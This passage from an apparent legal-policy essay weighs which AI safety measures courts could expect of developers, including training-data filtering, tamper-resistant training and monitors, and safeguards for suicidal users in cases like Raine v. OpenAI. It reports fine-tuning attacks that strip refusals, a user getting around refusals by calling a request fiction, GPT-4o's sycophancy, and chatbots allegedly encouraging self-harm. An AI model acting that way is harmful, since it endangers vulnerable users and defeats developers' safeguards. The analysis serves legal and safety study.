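Developers still need to train their models to refuse harmful requests. A teenager who downloads a chatbot has no reason to remove that training, so if he comes to harm, the question is how the model behaved as released. But if a criminal used a copy with the training removed, better refusal training would have added perhaps $4,400 to his costs.

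### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning revives knowledge that a model already has, so a developer could try never to teach the dangerous part. O'Brien and colleagues, who work at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The filter had two stages:

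1. A program searched every document for terms typical of research on dangerous biology. More than 91% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and discarded those that looked dangerous.

For the main part of training, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, 8.42% of the total, because they preferred losing some harmless text to leaving dangerous text in.

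The full process took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. At $2 an hour that comes to about $5,800. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model did, and this share should fall for larger models. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with N weights on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations. If filtering takes k operations per token, then

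filtering share = (k × D) / (6 × N × D) = k / 6N

A model ten times as large, trained on the same text, would have a filtering overhead of about 0.08%. A large developer could not plausibly claim that this was too burdensome. But each new danger needs its own list and classifier. A plaintiff also has to show that filtering was feasible when training began, which may be many months before the release.

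The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. On multiple-choice questions, they did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers had first removed questions that a model could guess, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology. A defendant whose customers are biologists could reply that those customers need the removed text, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that discarding so much may have effects that standard tests don't measure.

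The filtered models also resisted retraining far better than models with other protections. They held up well through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times what the earlier methods had withstood. That is still a small amount of computing. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $68 at the same rate of $2 per chip-hour, and anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands. The training material may be harder to get. The attacks used a ready-made collection from a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. Filtering therefore makes expert knowledge, rather than computing, the main thing an attacker needs, and an attacker who already has that knowledge has less need for the model.

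The protection from filtering largely disappears if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a research summary containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, although adding circuit breakers made them worse at using the summaries. When the researchers also fine-tuned the models, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breakers together. Web search gives an AI agent much the same help as these summaries. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, but a capable agent can find and combine far more papers than a novice could.

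Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a harmful habit from almost anywhere, while precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a developer can remove. If they are right, their study is of limited help to Jane Doe, because making a fake nude takes no rare facts. They also tested filtering only on text.

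Hacking is a poor fit too, because a model that writes good software has already learned most of what it needs to hack. But a developer can choose not to train that skill further. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If someone used the model to rob a bank, the bank could propose the same model without that practice as its alternative design. Z.ai would answer that people who defend computer systems also want the skill, and Fasano and colleagues concede this.

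Filtering for dangerous biology is a strong step 1 on the four-step scale, with some support from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues reached similar conclusions with models less than a tenth as large. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all said that they filter harmful content from training data, though none said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. A plaintiff could use those statements to show that filtering is affordable, but she would need O'Brien and colleagues' results to show that it prevents anything, and those come from small models not trained as chatbots.

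### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers would much rather remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model than start again. Unlearning tries to do this with further training that suppresses chosen knowledge. In tamper-resistant training, the developer also repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. The best-known version is TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues.

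O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate. They cite later evaluations by Che and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They also describe unlearning generally as easy to attack and prone to serious side effects. Their attempt to improve on filtering by teaching models false biology often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because even wrong text about biology helped them guess.

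In Texas, this evidence would weaken a plaintiff's case on both the reduction in risk and the product's utility. Ramakrishnan (2026) says that research on robust safeguards for open models has not yet succeeded and may never succeed. If the danger is biological knowledge, a better proposal is to combine filtering with circuit breakers, which together withstood more kinds of attack than either method alone.

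### Supplying a monitor with the weights

A developer can publish a monitor alongside the model, as Meta and OpenAI have done with their free classifiers, and configure the standard software to run it by default. Criminals will turn the monitor off, but a small company building a homework app will probably leave it on, particularly if it would otherwise have to write its own.

A plaintiff hurt by an ordinary user of another company's app could therefore sensibly argue that the developer should have supplied a monitor with the model. Supplying one costs the developer very little, because the company running the app pays for the computation, and researchers can still use the model without it. A supplied monitor would not help the victim of a determined attacker.

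### Releasing in stages

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the smallest version first and holding back the larger ones because it was worried about misuse. Developers now use staged release mainly to give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview while the public had no access to it.

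Open developers can also restrict early access to a model, but only until they release the weights. Axios reported that in August 2026 Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By late September anyone could download it. Few organisations can fix all their software in six weeks, so a plaintiff could argue that the delay should have been longer.

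The developer's best answer is that rivals would have released a comparable model anyway, so a delay by one developer helps only until they do. AISI estimates that the most capable open model it tested, GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. But the argument fails for a developer whose model is clearly ahead of other open models, and that developer's release also adds most to the danger.

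### Whether keeping the weights is an alternative design

The surest way to keep a monitor running is not to publish the weights. A plaintiff might argue that a hosted version of the same model is a safer design, and the developer would reply that it is a different product. A fixed roof would likewise make a convertible safer in a rollover, but the car would no longer be what convertible buyers want.

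The developer can cite several benefits of releasing the weights. Researchers who study how models work internally usually need them, and Ramakrishnan notes that open release lets academics and independent researchers do safety work that companies would otherwise control. Open models may also keep a few large firms from dominating the market. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone else. American open models may spread American influence over technical standards, although hostile governments can also download them.

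The strength of the plaintiff's argument for a hosted model depends largely on what people were using the model for. If she was hurt through an ordinary chat app, a hosted version would have served the app just as well. The developer could also have offered structured access, giving the weights to vetted researchers and a hosted service to everyone else. That would preserve much of the research benefit of an open release but little of the benefit to privacy or competition. On balance, the developer has the better argument under a test like the Texas one, because the freedom to run and alter the model is most of what an open release offers. A plaintiff would have a stronger argument if she proposed an open model trained on filtered data, which preserves that freedom.

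Negligence avoids this argument, because the jury can ask directly whether a careful company would have released the weights. Weil doubts that the jury will ask this, because negligence law usually examines how carefully people do something, not whether they should do it at all, and he thinks the decision to release a risky model is about whether to act at all. Ramakrishnan thinks the decision is more naturally treated as a question of how carefully the company acted, and adds that courts sometimes judge whether people should do something at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), the British judge Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they shouldn't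 play there.

He is probably right that courts would hear such a case, but the plaintiff could still lose. An open model that thousands of companies use safely differs from a drug that no patient should take, and jurors in a negligence case can count the model's benefits to researchers and competitors in the developer's favour. Ramakrishnan regards this weighing of benefits as a strength of negligence law. A court could also refuse to recognise any duty, on the ground that legislators should weigh so many competing interests. The claim looks strongest when a developer releases a model with exceptional abilities in weapons or hacking after little testing and with weak safeguards.

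### Models given away for free

Many developers give their weights away, but they can still be subject to product liability because the Restatement covers companies that hand out products to promote some other business. This arguably includes a firm that publishes a model to increase demand for its paid services. In Ramakrishnan's view, it almost certainly excludes a developer with no commercial motive, so the victim would have to sue in negligence. In California, the victim could not then rely on the rule that makes the manufacturer justify its design.

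He is wary of extending product liability law to close this gap. That law makes everyone in the chain of distribution liable for a defect, so a hobbyist who builds a free app on a downloaded model could owe damages for a flaw the hobbyist neither caused nor knew about.

Whatever the claim, the victim must connect her injury to a particular model, which is harder, though not always impossible, when the developer has no logs. The House committees' report, for example, describes attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

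### Companies that build on downloaded models

The chairs of the two House committees, both Republicans, were mainly worried about national security and American dependence on Chinese technology. Their findings matter for liability because they show how many businesses now stand between a model's developer and the person it might hurt. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public collection over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot AI model.

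Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had not paid one, so they have no contract under which to recover damages from it. An injured customer would also find it much easier to sue them than to sue a company in China. The claims available to the customer depend on what the business sells. Anysphere sells a product built around the model, so a court that treats software as a product could hold it responsible for defects inherited from the model. Airbnb mainly sells a service, so a claim against it would more likely be for negligence.

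Under either theory, the company's choice of model would come up. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive had called Qwen "fast and cheap", which a plaintiff's lawyer could quote to a jury. A company can reasonably choose a cheap model after testing it for the job, but it would be careless to assume that the model's safeguards match those of an American one. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that the chairs fear developers who train a model on another model's answers may copy its abilities without its safeguards.

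A company can't filter the training data of a model that somebody else has finished, but it controls nearly everything around the model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, red-teaming and policy enforcement as tasks that pass to whoever runs the model. In practice a company could:

- run a free classifier or an activation probe on every exchange
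- limit what an agent can do, for example by requiring staff to approve large refunds
- repeat its safety tests after every round of fine-tuning
- test for odd behaviour in its own line of work, since researchers have found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects
- keep logs, and a record of which model each product uses

Most of these safeguards are ordinary precautions, and a company of Airbnb's size would struggle to justify leaving them out. Even a mediocre monitor that wrongly stopped 0.5% of 80,000 daily exchanges would send only 400 a day to human staff. The tests after fine-tuning are easy to overlook, because a company that has only trained a model on its booking rules may not realise that the training also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

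The record of models would also help plaintiffs, because an expert witness can't test a model that nobody has identified. The public learned what Composer 2 was built on only after an independent developer worked it out. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product.

A company can also switch to a different model. DoorDash told the committees that switching could take up to six months where a model is part of a larger system, but that it could switch almost immediately for most other uses. For those uses, a plaintiff could name a better-protected model as the safer design and cite DoorDash's answer as evidence that switching was feasible.

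## Safeguards for users in distress

Many of the safeguards described so far protect other people from a user who means harm, but a fast-growing group of design claims in American courts concerns harm to users themselves. Families allege that chatbots encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions, and they name safeguards the developer left out. None of the cases described here had reached a verdict by early December 2026.

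### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. It alleges that ChatGPT became their son's confidant and gave him information about suicide methods. According to another law firm, Epstein Becker Green, the complaint also describes four earlier suicide attempts during which he was using the chatbot.

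The Raines say OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing happened as a result. This is their most important allegation about whether a safer design was feasible, because if it is true, OpenAI already had a detector and lacked only a response to it. They also say the company was able to cut off dangerous conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted text.

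OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer, the company says that Adam told the chatbot his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of the product and cites terms of service that forbid users from asking about self-harm, TechSpot reports. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI accuses the family of quoting selectively and has given the court full transcripts under seal.

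The 100 referrals could help either side. OpenAI can cite them as a safeguard that worked, while the Raines can reply that the system detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation. The misuse defence looks weaker, at least in California, where manufacturers have to plan for foreseeable misuse. A teenager confiding in a chatbot is among the easiest misuses to foresee.

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated the Raines' suit with 11 others and paused further challenges to the pleadings until a trial judge took over. Judge Ethan Schulman is now handling 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in these suits that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families would be left mainly with negligence claims.

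One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about Stoic philosophy, did not end the conversation or alert anyone when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, and later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group representing the family, says that Mathias, unlike Adam, had no history of mental health problems.

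### Garcia and the state lawsuits

The first of these cases to attract wide attention ended without a court ruling on the chatbot's design. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented or borrowed personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the company drew him into a sexual and emotional relationship with a chatbot built to seem human. She said it lacked adequate protections for minors and a working response to his suicidal remarks. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* recounts that the defendants first answered that the chatbot was a service producing protected speech. After the trial judge let most of her claims go ahead, Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with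 her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement does not prove that a safer design was available or that one would have saved him.

State attorneys general have since brought their own suits, mostly under consumer-protection law.

| State and date (2026) | Defendant | Main safety allegations | Stage in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, January | Character.AI's maker and its founders | Minors exposed to sexual and self-harm content; chatbots posing as therapists | New filing in October; company in bankruptcy |
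| Florida, June | OpenAI | Concerns similar to those of the October suits | Pending |
| Eight states, October | OpenAI | False safety claims, guardrails that users easily get around, poor age checks, flattery | Recently filed in separate state courts |
| Oregon, November | OpenAI | Inadequate age verification and parental controls | Recently filed |

In an October filing, Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's characters sometimes told users to cut or starve themselves, according to Horwitz's Reuters report, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (2026). The state wants $2,000 per wilful violation, and Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found no ruling on its claims.

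The eight states' suits share lawyers and long passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI told parents its products were safe when they were not. A state can win on that theory without proving that ChatGPT is a product, that an alternative design existed, or that ChatGPT caused any particular death. So the suits may settle little about feasible design, though they will put a lot of evidence about safeguards on the public record.

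Oregon's suit comes closer to an injury claim because it links the missing controls to a school shooting in British Columbia, according to EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026). In response to a similar private claim over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

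### Refusing to give instructions

The least controversial safeguard is training models to refuse to explain how to kill oneself. OpenAI says it has done this since early 2023, so the dispute is about how reliably its models refuse.

In the best-known independent test, *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and colleagues had 13 clinicians rate 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer would be. They then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions in the highest risk group, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. For questions between these extremes, the chatbots did not distinguish levels of risk as the clinicians did. The test covered only single questions to the models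 of that time, and McBain told Fortune (2025) that conversations that begin innocently "can evolve in various directions".

Refusing questions about suicide also has drawbacks. Novelists, nurses and worried parents have good reasons to ask, and a person in despair may take a curt refusal as another rejection. These drawbacks arise mostly when a chatbot refuses general questions. It can discuss suicide at length and still withhold details of method, which very few users need. The Raines allege that Adam got such details by saying they were for a story, and a developer could fix this by withholding the same details from fiction.

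### Detecting distress across a conversation

A message such as "I suppose none of it matters" is ambiguous by itself. It means something else after three weeks of talk about death. A detector can take account of this by keeping a running score. In one simple version, a classifier gives each message a risk score r, and the system updates a total s:

s(new) = 0.9 × s(old) + r

If every message scores 0.2, none triggers an alarm set at 0.5 per message, but the running total rises towards 2 and passes 1.5 at the fourteenth message. Multiplying the total by 0.9 before adding each new score reduces the weight of old messages, so one bad evening doesn't keep a user flagged for months. A more capable system would have a language model read the whole history.

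The chatbots themselves have been weakest in long conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards are less reliable in long interactions because parts of the safety training may degrade. In OpenAI's example, the model might give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI will find it hard to explain that admission away to a jury, although it dates from four months after Adam's death and doesn't show when OpenAI first knew about the problem.

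Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) shows that the length of a test greatly affects its results. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed clear risk, and its successor, Opus 4.5, to 98.6%. In conversations of several turns, the rates were 56% and 86%. When the models continued older conversations that had already gone wrong, the rates were 36% and 70%. A developer that tested only single messages would have seen almost no difference between the two models. Claude Fable 5.1 still has lapses in long conversations.

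The main drawback of detection is false alarms. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a service with 100 million weekly users, that would be 150,000 people. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would raise about 1.13 million alarms a week, and only 12% of them would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% instead, 57% of its alarms would be correct.

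Whether those error rates are acceptable depends on the response to each alarm. A million unnecessary helpline messages would annoy people and do little other harm. If staff spent two minutes on each alarm, the looser detector would need about 940 full-time reviewers. A million unnecessary calls to parents or the police would be intolerable. A sensible system would probably use a low threshold for gentle responses and a much higher one for intrusive ones.

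### Routing to a safer model or a crisis service

When a detector flags a conversation, the service can send it to a model that handles such cases better. OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models in September 2025. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later reported results for a version of GPT-5 updated with help from more than 170 clinicians. The table shows what share of answers met OpenAI's standard in difficult test conversations.

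| Subject | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

In a separate comparison, clinicians judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o, the model Adam used. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations.

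OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and built the automatic grader, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures also measure the model's answers, not deaths among users. They are still useful to plaintiffs because OpenAI raised one score from 27% to 92% in about two months, which suggests that the work could have been done some time earlier.

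Referring users to a crisis service is even cheaper. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on a peer-support app that detected users in crisis. The app gave some users a list of services. It asked others what might stop them from calling and addressed those worries in a short exchange. The second group was 23% more likely to report having used a service, though the trial didn't show whether this saved lives. The result suggests that addressing users' worries about calling works better than repeating the same phone number 100 times, and it was published six years before Adam died.

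### Ending the conversation or alerting someone

Several plaintiffs say that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation. Ending it is easy and prevents the next harmful answer, but the user can open a new chat in seconds and may be alone. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, it instructed the models not to do so when a user might be at risk of suicide. A defendant could cite that choice as evidence that careful developers reject the plaintiff's design. A plaintiff would do better to propose that the chatbot stop the dangerous part, such as the role play or the help with a farewell note, and stay available to talk about getting help.

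Alerting a person does more than any on-screen message can. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their accounts to their teenagers'. If the system detects possible acute distress, a small team reviews the case and can contact the parent by email, text or phone notification. No published trial shows how often these alerts arrive in time. They reach only families that have linked their accounts, and the Habibs thought their son was "totally safe", so they would have had no obvious reason to link theirs.

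Alerting a parent can put some teenagers in danger. It could reveal that a child is gay to a family that will throw him out, or let an abusive father find out that his daughter has been talking about the abuse. Trained staff can sometimes notice this risk and choose another contact, which is a good reason to have a person review the case before anyone is contacted. Adult users could name a trusted contact in advance, which avoids most of the objection about consent but doesn't help people who haven't named anyone.

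Staff review also reduces users' privacy. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because ChatGPT conversations are so private. In 2026 two users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A developer can therefore be sued both for reading conversations and for failing to act on them. Clearly telling users that other people may read their chats would address much of the privacy complaint, but it might also lead people to stop confiding. The harder problem is that some adults would confide in a chatbot because it will tell nobody else.

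### Estimating age

Parental alerts and stricter rules for minors only work if the service can identify minors. Asking for a date of birth is nearly useless. In January 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction, which estimates a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when it is active and how the person uses it. Users it classifies as minors get a more restricted version, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age, for example with a selfie.

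Software that estimates users' ages could make many errors. Suppose a tenth of a service's users are minors, and the software recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Of every 1,000 users, it would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults and miss 10 minors. A third of the restricted users would therefore be adults, who would have to accept the restrictions or submit a picture of themselves. Many parents consider this a modest burden compared with the protection, but adults who fear data leaks may reasonably disagree.

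Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. A year later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The episode still helps a plaintiff, because a company whose main product was such conversations decided it could operate without offering them to children. However, its later bankruptcy lets a defendant argue about how much the restriction cost the business.

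### Reducing flattery

A model learns to flatter when its training rewards answers that people like. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an example. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the signals that had limited flattery, and the model began endorsing nearly anything, including users' doubts and impulses. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days.

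Adam died about two weeks before that update, so it can't have affected him, but his family's lawyer told PolitiFact that the earlier version "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". The plaintiffs in the coordinated suits make the same complaint about GPT-4o generally, and also object to its memory for intimate details and its human mannerisms.

Flattery may be most dangerous for people with delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit continue alongside a state case brought for Adams's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether the allegation is true.

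OpenAI has shown that developers can reduce flattery. In its tests, the share of flattering answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to 5.2% with the main GPT-5 model. Outsiders can't check those figures on real conversations, and no one has shown how much the change reduced suicides or psychotic episodes.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained of losing a companion that OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Some of them probably had the kind of dependence that the lawsuits describe, but others may have been getting real help. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said that it had stopped them from considering suicide (Maples et al., 2024). The survey had no comparison group and could not include users who had died. A jury should still count the users who may have been helped when it weighs the disadvantages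 of an alternative design, especially if the alternative is to remove the companion altogether, which would take away much more than making it less flattering.

### Whether the safeguard would have changed the outcome

Feasibility is probably the easier part of these cases for the families to prove. By the time Adam died, Character.AI, a far smaller company than OpenAI, already had pop-ups directing users to a crisis line, a separate model for teenagers and weekly activity reports for parents. Most of OpenAI's improvements came after his death. California bars the use of later repairs as evidence of negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply in strict liability. The Raines could therefore show jurors the October 2025 results to support their strict liability claim, but not to prove negligence.

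They must still prove causation. The civil standard is more likely than not. If P₀ is the risk of death without the safeguard and P₁ the risk with it, the chance that the omission made the difference is roughly

(P₀ − P₁) / P₀

which exceeds 50% only if the safeguard would have more than halved the risk. OpenAI's figure of 52% fewer undesirable answers would barely pass, even on the generous assumption that deaths fall in step with bad answers.

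An alert prevents a death only if several steps succeed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system detects the danger, an 80% chance that the parent sees the message in time, and a 60% chance that the parent then prevents the death. The chance that all three happen is 43%, so the claim fails. If the conversations would have set off two independent alerts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 68%. Repeated alerts to the same family aren't really independent, so 68% is too high. But the example shows why a record of months of warning signs helps a plaintiff much more than one ambiguous hint on the user's last night.

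Jurors rarely calculate like this, and courts let them use common sense. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a passenger thrown from her seat on a city bus said there should have been a handrail within reach. The Supreme Court of California let a jury decide, without expert evidence, whether one would have helped her. Similarly, if a boy wrote that he wanted someone to stop him, jurors who had read the transcript could judge whether he would have accepted help.

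Suicide adds a further difficulty because courts have often treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is liable only if his conduct produced an impulse the person could not control. The court was more willing to impose liability when a defendant intended to cause serious mental distress. That may be partly why the October suits allege deliberate encouragement of suicide as well as negligence. OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), which held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a psychiatrist. The comparison is imperfect because the pastors were not selling a product that allegedly discussed suicide methods.

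When carelessness is clear, courts sometimes let jurors infer that it caused the harm, as in *Zuchowicz*. The Supreme Court of California went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), where a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required, and nobody saw it happen. The court made the motel prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness.

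A chatbot that detects a crisis and tells nobody resembles a pool without a lifeguard. The analogy is weaker on evidence, because the company usually has a complete transcript, but a transcript can't show how the user would have answered a different reply. Nobody knows this because the developer didn't intervene, which seems a fair argument for shifting the burden of proof to the developer when its own software had flagged the danger repeatedly. Shifting the burden is much less fair when the signs were faint, or when the model had already urged the user to get help and the user had refused. No court had yet applied *Haft* to a chatbot in any of the cases described here.

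### What statutes already require

New York and California now require some of these safeguards by law, which weakens the argument that they are not feasible. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is a machine, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation of the California law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is larger.

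Once legislators require a measure and companies comply, a defendant can hardly say that the measure was impossible or too expensive. The statute can also support a claim of negligence per se, under which a California court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law, the breach caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Four of the eight earliest ChatGPT suits use this theory, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Those four predate the new act, and their lawyers cite California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and aiding a suicide.

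Senate Bill 243 was not yet in force when Adam Raine died, but it was when Mathias Habib died. Habib's family could argue that a chatbot which romanticised a boy's death had no effective protocol. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a companion, and that the act does not protect users in Lebanon. The first reply is uncertain, because the act's definition covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs through a continuing relationship, and many people use ChatGPT that way.

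The act settles feasibility only for the measures it names. It doesn't require operators to alert a parent, estimate age or reduce flattery, so a plaintiff must still prove that those designs are feasible. The act's obligations add to existing law, so complying with them doesn't excuse a company from its other duties. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, stating how many crisis referrals they made and describing their protocols. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. These reports will let an expert compare companies' safeguards without waiting for a lawsuit to force the companies to disclose their files.

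## How expectations should move as techniques improve

OpenAI introduced most of its protections for users in distress after Adam Raine died. His parents' case therefore depends partly on which date a court uses, and on what a careful developer could have done by then. Other safeguards raise the same difficulty, because a method may be untested when a developer trains a model but routine by the time the model harms someone.

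### Known, available and customary

A safety method is known once somebody has disclosed enough for an expert to understand it. It is available once a company could buy it, or build it in a reasonable time. It is customary once competitors generally use it. Lawyers and witnesses often treat these as the same thing. The California Supreme Court's *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018) distinguishes custom, or "what is done", from the state of the art, or "what can be done".

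The three can be years apart. The table gives rough dates for monitors that watch a chatbot for help with weapons.

| Date | Known | Available | Customary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | General classifiers for harmful text, with little evidence against skilled attackers | Llama Guard, free since 2023 | Not for monitors this specialised |
| Mid-2025 | Constitutional classifiers, at about 24% extra computation | A large developer could build them from the published method | Anthropic and few others |
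| Late 2026 | Monitors that start with a probe, at about 1% extra | Free classifiers that follow a written policy, and public instructions for probes | The largest American developers |

In mid-2024, a large developer could reasonably defend not having such a monitor. By late 2026, it would have to explain why a known, cheap method that its main rivals used was wrong for its own product.

### When a whole industry lags

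In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia, each towing three barges of coal up the Atlantic coast. A government station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. Four other tugs took shelter behind the Delaware breakwater, and three of their captains later testified that they had heard forecasts by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* kept going. Their radios belonged to the captains, one was home-made, and neither worked properly. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank.

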